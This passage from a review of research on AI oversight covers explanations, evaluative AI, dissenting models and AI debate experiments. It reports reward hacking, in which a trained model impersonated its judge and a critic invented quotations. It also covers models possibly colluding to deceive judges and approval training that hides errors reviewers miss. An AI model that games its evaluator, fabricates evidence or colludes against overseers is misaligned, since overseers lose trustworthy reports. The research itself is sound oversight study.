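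A better test would add a final stage to Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Every group would use the same AI, without explanations, on new questions, some of which the AI would answer incorrectly. If contrastive explanations had taught people to detect errors, the groups that had seen them would have a higher d′ than the others. Repeating the test weeks later would show whether the benefit lasted.

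The explanations in the training stage would also need to include some false statements, because a real tool's explanations might. Buçinca and colleagues used only true statements, and they warn that explanations which teach well could spread misinformation. An overseer who had come to believe a tool's false statements would be less likely to catch them.

A study of self-driving cars comes closer to testing what people can do once they no longer have the explanations. *Towards Accountability* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues) reports that contrastive explanations can help people work out who is responsible for what happens on the road. Omeiza (2022) describes the 101-person experiment in detail in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*.

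Participants saw 24 driving scenarios as sequences of pictures, with captions in which the car explained its actions. One group read why the car did what it did, and another read why it didn't do something else. For example, the car might say that it couldn't continue because a vehicle had pulled out of a side road. A third group read what would happen if the car acted in a certain way, and a fourth read only what it was doing. Everyone then took a 30-question quiz about driving scenarios that came without explanations.

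The "why not" group averaged 20.2 correct answers and the "why" group 17.8. Winikoff summarises this as no significant difference in understanding, but the "why not" group did significantly better on the ten questions about who had broken the rules of the road. It was also better at predicting the car's next action, while the "why" group did best at choosing statements that fitted a scene.

The difference may have come more from the content of the captions than from the contrast. In near-misses and collisions, the "why" captions described the particular offence, while the "why not" captions ended by stating the general rule. The scenarios also used invented road signs and traffic that drove on the right, which was unfamiliar to many British participants. Stating the rules clearly would have helped them identify offenders even without a foil.

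As in other studies, people's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. The "why" group rated its explanations 3.83 out of five, while the "why not" group rated its own 3.34. Trust did not increase more among people who did better on the quiz.

Identifying who broke a rule is a form of error detection, and participants did it without an explanation to look at. But the offenders in the scenarios were other vehicles, so the quiz didn't test whether people would notice a mistake by the self-driving car itself.

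## Explanations that argue for several answers

In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, explanations that defended the AI's answer against a rival did not change overreliance. A tool can also show an argument for the rival answer, and it can hide its own recommendation. If the tool has mistaken calcium for blood, the radiologist then sees an argument for calcification as well as one for haemorrhage. But when the tool is right, the radiologist also sees an argument for a wrong answer. So these explanations help only if the right answer usually has the better argument and people can tell which argument is better.

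### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence never recommends an answer, but asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. At a talk with more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, yet most AI tools that provide explanations work like Bluster.

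Miller groups contrastive explanation with Bluster's approach, despite having done much to popularise it. Miller calls such explanations persuasive, because they mention an alternative only to argue against it. They don't help the radiologist compare calcium with leftover dye, for instance. Miller proposes replacing them with evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option and doesn't necessarily recommend any of them. The person decides which options to look at.

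Miller illustrates this with a mock-up of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which highlights the three reasonably likely diagnoses out of seven. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. Doctors are less likely to fixate on one diagnosis when the tool highlights three than when it highlights only one, though it could still fail to highlight the right one.

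The argument for this design rests on how experts make decisions. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that people use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. Good decision makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. A recommendation interferes with this process by encouraging people to fixate on one option.

Miller also cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This suggests that a list of possibilities may not help much unless it comes with evidence that could rule some out.

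Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. Evaluative AI is also unlikely to reduce cognitive load, and users may like it less than a plain recommendation. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where someone has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study that uses evaluative AI, also says that users need this time.

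Evaluative AI also changes the overseer's job. A radiologist who sees no recommendation is making a diagnosis with the AI's help rather than checking its output. Experimenters can still compare people's answers with the answer the AI would have given, and count a different answer as a rejection. In practice, though, a tool can withhold its answer only if a person is going to decide anyway, which excludes tasks where the overseer reviews a report the AI has already written.

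### Two arguments about one claim

The fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, with one argument for each verdict. It used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, which is now several generations old, but the design is still informative. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others. For each claim, software found the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and ChatGPT based its explanations on them. Its ordinary explanations reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

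Each of five groups of 16 people saw different material, and each person judged 20 claims. In the table, "AI right" and "AI wrong" refer to the verdict in the ordinary explanation, even for groups that never saw that explanation. The last two columns are approximate and were calculated from the group averages with the formulas given earlier. Because every claim is either true or false, a correct answer when the AI is wrong counts as a rejection of its verdict.

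| What people saw | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy, AI right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Explanation with a verdict | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Compared with the ordinary explanation, the two-sided explanation raised accuracy by 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the AI was right. Both differences were statistically significant. Discrimination (d′) barely changed, but the response bias c fell sharply. The invented overseers A and B differed in almost exactly the same way.

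Replacing ChatGPT's ordinary explanations with two-sided ones would leave overall accuracy unchanged if ChatGPT were wrong on 0.14/(0.14 + 0.21), or 40%, of the claims. It was wrong on only 22%, so the switch would have lowered accuracy by about six points. The switch would still have been worthwhile if a missed error were more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Each group made only about 70 judgements on claims where the AI was wrong, so chance could change the difference in d′ by about 0.5 in either direction. A useful improvement in discrimination is therefore still possible, but the averages don't show one.

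People shown the Wikipedia passages did about as well as those shown the two-sided explanations when the AI was wrong and slightly better when it was right, though neither difference was significant. The passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for an ordinary explanation and 2.7 minutes for both together. Showing both gave the highest d′ in the table, but the lead over the passages alone is far too small to be meaningful.

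Participants also wrote down how they had decided. With two-sided explanations, 41.8% of the responses were based on which side was more convincing. One participant thought the supporting argument was "trying too hard". Judging this way is risky when a model can invent facts for either side. One false claim said that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The model correctly ranked him fifth in the refuting argument, but in the supporting argument it repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia, and nothing in the wording showed which argument to believe.

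In another 26.9% of responses, people noticed that both arguments led to the same answer. When asked to explain why a true claim was false, ChatGPT occasionally wrote that the claim was true. This clue was useful to participants, but it depended on the model failing to follow the instruction. A more capable model might argue well for either side, and the clue would disappear unless its designers told it to point out when a case was weak.

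In 40.7% of the cases where people rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, they noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim said that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York. So an overseer can sometimes catch an error from a single argument if it includes enough detail to contradict its conclusion.

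### Many possible answers

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a much larger experiment. The experiment tested whether AI could help people choose the right law when reporting illegal content online. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such content and explain why they think it is illegal.

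The 450 participants all lived in Germany. Each looked through a feed of 12 invented social media posts, two of which were illegal. For example, one pair of illegal posts displayed banned symbols, and another pair called for arson. Participants had to report the illegal posts under the right provision of German law, choosing from a list modelled on Facebook's reporting form, which has more than 20 entries.

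One group of 150 people worked without AI. Another 150 used a conventional version of the AI, which suggested one provision with a short rationale. The remaining 150 used an evaluative version, which gave arguments for and against the candidate provisions but made no suggestion. Each person with AI received correct assistance on one illegal post and incorrect assistance on the other. When the assistance was incorrect, the evaluative version gave stronger arguments for the same wrong provision that the conventional version suggested.

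| | Suggestion with rationale | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision, AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision, AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time, AI right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The gain of 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong is large and clearly significant. The loss of 4.7 points when it was right could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the two versions were equally accurate. The difference in time was borderline significant.

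The break-even error rate is 4.7/(4.7 + 28), or about 14%. If the true loss were 13 points, which the data don't exclude, the break-even rate would be about 32%.

d′ is harder to calculate because there were many possible answers. When the AI is right, anyone who rejects its answer must be wrong, so the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect answers. But when the AI is wrong, people can reject its answer and still choose another wrong one, as most who rejected it did in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, so the share of correct answers understates the hit rate.

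Sekwenz and colleagues report how often people chose the correct provision, not how often they rejected the wrong one. Treating these as the same gives an approximate d′ of 1.0 for the suggestion with a rationale and 1.6 for evaluative AI. The true hit rates must be at least as high as the figures used, so both d′ values are probably too low, and the gap between them could be larger or smaller. Response bias was also lower with evaluative AI, at about 0.1 compared with 0.6 for the suggestion with a rationale. The break-even rate doesn't require treating the two measures as the same, because it depends only on how many answers were correct.

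The benefit depended on the kind of error. Evaluative AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 11 when the error was a near-miss, meaning a plausible but incorrect provision, such as incitement to crime for a post that incited hatred. The estimates imply a factor of about 4 for provisions that were related but too broad, and about 0.8, or roughly no benefit, for irrelevant provisions, such as one on forging data for a post about refugees. People given a conventional suggestion already rejected most of the irrelevant provisions, so there was less to gain. This pattern is good for oversight because people tend to miss plausible errors.

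Participants also had to explain in writing why the post was illegal, and two trained annotators rated these explanations on four qualities, including the depth of the reasoning and how many of the relevant legal elements they covered. Although people with evaluative AI had chosen better provisions, none of the average differences between the groups' ratings was significant, and all were smaller than 0.2 on a five-point scale. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that the arguments helped people revise a choice but not build their own case. The form also prompted everyone to identify the legal elements and the evidence, which may have hidden a difference between the groups.

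Another reason for caution is that part of the 28-point gain may come from how the researchers prepared the material. In the evaluative version, many provisions outside the main comparison had weak or minimal arguments, and some had only placeholder text. If the correct provision was one of the few with properly developed arguments, participants could have narrowed down a long list by noticing which provisions had fuller text, without weighing any evidence. A tool without information about which options matter couldn't give them this clue.

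### Was it the arguments or the missing recommendation?

Both experiments changed the arguments and removed the recommendation at the same time. People who saw arguments for several answers may have caught more errors because they had better evidence, or because they had no recommendation to copy.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, came closest to separating these causes. Their 302 participants judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age, location and quality of construction. The AI was wrong about six of the 12 houses.

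To explain its answers, the software calculated how strongly each feature x supported each price category h:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

This is called the weight of evidence. If a feature is three times as common among expensive houses as among the rest, it counts as log 3 in favour of "high". A feature that is more common among the rest gets a negative weight. The software treated the features as independent, so it could add their weights to get a total for each price category. Each category had the same number of houses, so the software predicted the one with the highest total.

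One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The last saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. The d′ values are again approximate and calculated from the averages, here using actual rates of disagreement with the AI's prediction.

| What people saw | Overreliance | Underreliance | d′ |
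|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.28 |
| Same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.12 |
| Evidence for all prices, recommendation hidden | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.61 |

Hiding the recommendation cut overreliance by about 20 points but raised underreliance by even more. People became less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Adding evidence for the other prices left overreliance almost unchanged and lowered underreliance by 17 points. So the improvement in d′ appeared only when people could compare the evidence for different answers.

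However, the second group had an unusually hard task. They saw which features counted for and against a prediction, but not which price was predicted. Many ignored the evidence and relied on what they already knew about houses. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if a tool hid its recommendation but left the explanation easy to understand.

The overall benefit was also modest. Le and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between people's confidence in an answer and whether it was right (lower is better). People who saw all the evidence scored 0.267, and those who saw the recommendation scored 0.290. Anyone who was 50% confident in every answer would have scored 0.25, so even the best group was slightly overconfident or poorly calibrated in some other way. Each group took about 18 minutes, so the extra evidence didn't noticeably slow people down.

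In a second experiment, 95 people did the same task and explained their answers. Those who saw evidence for every price used it more often than the other groups. Some noticed when two prices had similar support and concluded that the case was uncertain, which a single recommendation would not have shown them. But for one house whose correct price was "high", all the evidence supported "medium", with strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium".

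Showing evidence for every answer does nothing about errors in the evidence itself. If the tool has misread the scan, the evidence for calcification may be as wrong as the evidence for haemorrhage. Overseers can discount some of it, but only if they have the background knowledge to tell which features are irrelevant. Le and colleagues give the example of a clinician who ignores dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, however much weight the software gives it. Showing evidence for every answer also doesn't completely hide the AI's recommendation, because anyone who adds up the weights can work out what it predicted.

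The house-price evidence has one advantage over the arguments ChatGPT wrote about Joe Torre. The software calculated the weights for all three prices in the same way, so a larger total meant that its model gave more support to that price. When people ask a language model to argue for each side, one argument can be more persuasive even if the model gives that side no more support. This might explain why d′ rose in the housing study but not in the fact-checking one, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

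### Adding a dissenting view to a visible recommendation

In Le and colleagues' study, no group saw both the recommendation and evidence for every price. Another kind of experiment partly fills this gap by showing people the recommendation with an argument against it.

In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) took the argument for the other answer from a second AI model. Their 178 participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews and the same AI predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group saw only the predictions, and another also saw highlighted words that supported them. A third group was also told that the second model disagreed, and saw the words that supported its prediction. A fourth group saw an explanation from the original model that highlighted words supporting each answer, genuine and fake.

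Adding the dissenting model significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanation but did not significantly change accuracy. Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have fallen if people had merely started rejecting right predictions too, but that depends on the error rate. The AI was wrong on eight of 20 predictions (40%), so accuracy stays the same if underreliance rises by two-thirds as much as overreliance falls. Overseer B had a break-even rate of 43% without being any better than A at spotting errors, so a simple shift in the threshold would produce much the same result here.

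The full version of *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) gives further evidence for this reading. In it, 45 people did the task without AI and got 61% of the reviews right. Their answers agreed only slightly with the AI's predictions (0.115, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw an ordinary explanation, but about the same as without AI among those who saw a dissenting one. In effect, the two models' influences cancelled out, and people relied on their own judgement.

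This did not make them less accurate, because the AI was right on only 60% of these reviews, about as often as people working alone. Across all the reviews, the AI was about 87% accurate. If a dissenting view made people ignore an AI that accurate, they would lose most of its benefit.

The group that saw highlights on both sides from one model also read arguments for both answers, but their overreliance was significantly higher than with the dissenting model. In a similar 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for an AI's top two predictions while its recommendation stayed visible. People were no more accurate than when they saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence. So when a recommendation is on the screen, evidence for another answer may not help much unless someone or something endorses that answer.

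A second opinion can also change how much people rely on an AI when it comes without an argument. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI recommended an answer for each of the 20 reviews and was right about 15 of them. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answer, with no reasons. This second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, but did not significantly change accuracy. People who saw it took longer and were more confident in their correct answers. In a follow-up with 516 people, the results were similar whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI.

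In one group, the second opinions agreed with the AI on only about 30% of the reviews, or six out of 20. The AI was wrong on at most five of the other 14, so at least nine second opinions contradicted a correct recommendation. People in this group reduced their overreliance the most, but second opinions that disagree with the AI so often give people little help in deciding when to overrule it.

### When disagreement is informative

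A dissenting view is more useful if it appears mainly when the AI is wrong. Lu and colleagues let people ask for a second opinion instead of always showing one. Across all 336 participants, the results followed the same general pattern as before. But when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, participants who asked at least once relied less on wrong recommendations without rejecting correct ones more often. This is promising, though people who ask for advice may differ from those who don't, even when researchers choose a similar comparison group.

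A system could also show a dissenting view only when two models disagree. Computer tests by Reingold and colleagues can be used to estimate how well this would work. The main model misclassified 38 of 320 reviews. A second model, trained in the ordinary way, disagreed with it on about 28 reviews and was right on 11 to 15 of those, depending on the training settings. The main model was therefore wrong in about 40% to 55% of the disagreements, compared with 12% of all reviews. Even if dissent only lowers the overseer's threshold for rejecting the main model's answer, it is much more likely to help in these cases.

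The researchers also trained models to disagree more often, so that more reviews would have a dissenting explanation. With the strongest setting of one method, disagreements nearly doubled to about 53. But the second model was right, and the main model wrong, in only about 14 of them, so most of the added disagreements were with correct answers. Another technique retrains a model until it gives the opposite answer, which can produce a dissenting explanation for almost any review. These explanations would appear whether the main model was right or wrong, so the overseer could not treat their presence alone as a sign of error.

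Ordinary disagreement between the two models would not have revealed most of the errors, because the second model repeated 23 to 27 of the main model's 38 mistakes. An overseer who had learned to look closely only when the models disagreed could easily take their agreement as a sign that the answer was right.

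## Debate between models and dialogue with the overseer

ChatGPT had no chance to rebut either of its two arguments about Joe Torre, and the reader couldn't ask questions about them. In an exchange, each side can dispute the other's claims, and the overseer can ask about whatever seems doubtful.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two copies of a model defend opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. If the copies disagree about the density of a patch on a scan, for example, a radiologist acting as judge can settle the dispute by measuring the patch, without reassessing the whole scan.

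Debate depends on false claims being harder to defend than true ones. A debater with the wrong answer must at some point say something false or draw a bad inference, and an equally capable opponent can point it out. If pointing out the flaw usually wins the debate, a model trained to win debates should learn that honesty is the best strategy.

### When a false claim might win

The assumption can fail in several ways. The Alignment Project, the research fund behind AISI's agenda on human error, describes two that OpenAI found in experiments with human debaters. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making an argument so complicated that its flaw was hard to find. In the second case, the honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

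One remedy for ambiguity is cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier snapshot of the opponent, which can't adjust its definitions to suit what the opponent said later. This kind of questioning is possible with software but only partly with people. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, addresses the hidden flaws, but nobody had tested it empirically when the fund published its agenda.

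Advanced models might also cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate as a way for weak AI judges to score stronger models, and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong.

### Early experiments with human judges

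The first experiments used people as debaters. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story, which they saw alone, with quotations the writers had picked out, or with both quotations and arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help further. The researchers suspected this was because the writers hadn't rebutted each other's arguments.

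*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested whether reading arguments and counter-arguments helps people answer questions about a story. Writers supplied the counter-arguments, and 16 judges, chosen for their good results in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Neither difference was significant.

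Julian Michael and colleagues again used human debaters in 2023, but got a better result by hiding the story from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar set-up. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers.

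The debaters in these two experiments had information that the judges lacked, so part of the benefit may have come from the quotations the debaters revealed. A radiologist, by contrast, can already see the scan and needs help interpreting it.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the exchange between debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effect of the exchange from the effect of reading a case for each answer. It includes "double consultancy", in which an AI judge reads both cases but neither side responds to the other.

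| What the AI judge read | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Separate cases for both answers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the gain came from reading both sides. The exchange added almost nothing on easy questions and about four percentage points on hard ones. One-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

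Newer experiments measure what judges believe before and after a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o, with access to relevant sources, played either both debaters or a single consultant, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

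In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered technologies that most people know little about. For example, one debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other argued that it only funded exploratory research into them. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text to quote from.

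| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate led to significantly higher accuracy than consultancy overall (70.1% vs 60.0%), though not among the sceptics alone. The consultant talked judges with mainstream views out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

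The 16-point gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment is significant but probably an overestimate. The judges started below chance, so some would have improved even if the debate had only made them guess again. Two more groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% before the debate to 59% after it, a smaller but more reliable gain. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Their confidence did help predict whether they were right. In a pooled analysis, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so an organisation could send the less confident cases to someone else.

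### How often the consultant is wrong

Both experiments compared debate with a consultant who was wrong about half the time, a baseline that favours debate. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that judges rejected 37% of the consultant's wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.7, with a strong tendency to accept answers (c is also about 0.7).

Because a debate has no single AI answer to accept or reject, we can pick one side at random and treat its answer as the output under review. People with 70% accuracy would then reject 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.05. The debate group was slightly more accurate to begin with, but that accounts for only about a quarter of the difference. So debate seems to have made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to reject answers.

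Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by 33 points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the answer was right. Debate therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time. If the AI were wrong only 20% of the time and judges behaved the same way, they would be more accurate with the consultant (about 75%) than with a debate (70%). They might do better still by combining the debate with the knowledge that the AI is usually right, but neither experiment tested this.

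### When people know what the AI thinks

Overseers often know the AI's answer before they start checking it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in two experiments in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, so an overseer who expects the AI to be right may interpret the evidence as supporting its answer.

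In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave their best guess, questioned an OpenAI language model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own guess, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

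Four of the eight planned hypotheses held up. After the conversation, people were more accurate, gave the right answer a higher probability and moved towards the model's guess, though less so when the guess was wrong. The other four failed:

- People with the model did not do better than the model alone. They were 71% accurate, significantly below its 75%.
- Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly increase the gain in accuracy.
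- It did not significantly increase the gain in the probability people gave to the right answer.
- It did not make people significantly better at following right guesses more than wrong ones.

An unplanned analysis was more encouraging. People who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't when the model's guess was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. If that whole difference came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions was about 16 points higher with the arguments.

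This is a good reason to run another experiment, but it doesn't show that the arguments helped people tell right guesses from wrong ones, because they also made people less inclined to follow the model in general. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds people gave to the model's guess by about three with the arguments and by about five without them. The arguments could have just raised people's threshold for accepting a guess, and the planned test for a more selective change found no evidence of one. The people who read the arguments were also less well calibrated, because the others put more confidence in a model that was usually right.

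### What people gained by asking questions

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's guess was wrong, or 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant had misclicked, already known the answer, consulted an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the 192 wrong guesses, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from its replies.

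Questioning exposed some errors, but largely because the model was inconsistent. An overseer would find fewer contradictions in a model that is consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people.

Asking a model more questions doesn't always help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people without it. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if the conversation went beyond one turn. People using the chatbot may have done better by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

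The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

All three planned hypotheses failed. The list of suggested questions did not significantly improve accuracy (73% with it and 74% without), the final probability people gave to the right answer, or the gain in that probability. In the first wave, which had 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, which paid a bonus for each correct answer but was also smaller. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful, so a better list might have helped.

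People also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing the research, even with the bonus. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of its claims made the whole answer seem more credible. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were 73% accurate, about the same as everyone else, though two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment.

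Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it favours. They knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with a leading model used this way. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment isn't such a test, because it assigned the consultant's answers. Experiments with human judges therefore show that debate can beat an adviser who is wrong half the time, but they haven't yet shown that it improves on a good model's own advice.

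### More persuasive models

Debate should have its greatest advantage when the AI is very persuasive. A persuasive consultant makes wrong answers more convincing as well as right ones, but in a debate the honest side becomes more persuasive too. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, while more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

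The advantage depends on the two sides staying evenly matched, which training can disrupt. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge's approval as its only reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

The model improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, a failure called reward hacking. The model had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

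In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 − r when the solver's was r. With the critic, the judge stayed much better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

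But the critic could also fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often failed to notice. Adding a turn for the solver to reply made the judge more reliable.

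### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training for approval also changes which errors remain. They consider the plan to have AI agents do AI safety research, including research into whether the next model is safe to use. Much of this work has no clear standard of correctness, and people judge it in systematically flawed ways. Training on those judgements teaches agents to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

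An invented example shows how this affects an overseer. Suppose 100 reports contain 12 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 8 subtle ones, of which they catch 25%. They catch about 13 of the 20 errors and miss 7. Training then removes 10 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 4 of the remaining 10 errors and miss 6. The share of errors they catch has fallen from 64% to 38%, although they miss slightly fewer errors.

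When the remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers miss, reviewers become less useful, and people could become overconfident if they take a clean review as proof of safety. This alone doesn't make the outputs worse, but they do become worse if training also creates new errors that look right, as happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model on the judge's approval alone. Kenton and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which showed that training on human feedback can reward convincing but factually flawed outputs.

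Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents are under stronger pressure to satisfy reviewers than human researchers are, though they accept that science has progressed despite this pressure on humans. They add that scientists correct their mistakes through repeated trials, whereas a mistaken judgement that an advanced AI is safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

Another reply, based on debate, is to train a critic to find the errors that reviewers miss. Kenton and colleagues' results support this for mathematics, where each problem has a definite answer, but their judge was an AI. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate will be enough for safety research. Breaking a question into smaller disputes still leaves some that need difficult judgement, such as how relevant an experiment is. The judge must also combine the results, and ten studies that share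 a mistaken assumption provide much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. A critic could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to decide how much it weakens the evidence.

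## Explanations an overseer can check

Debate is meant to reduce a hard question to one small point that a judge can check. A single explanation could do the same if it pointed the overseer to something they could look up or measure. This suggests the hypothesis that an explanation exposes errors only if checking it is easier than doing the task from scratch, which would explain why some explanations expose errors and most don't. A paragraph defending "haemorrhage" may fail that test, because checking it could take the radiologist as long as reading the scan.

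### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat overreliance as a choice. An overseer can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, or engage with the task by doing it alone or checking the answer. People weigh the effort against the benefit, mostly without noticing, and choose whichever option seems more worthwhile.

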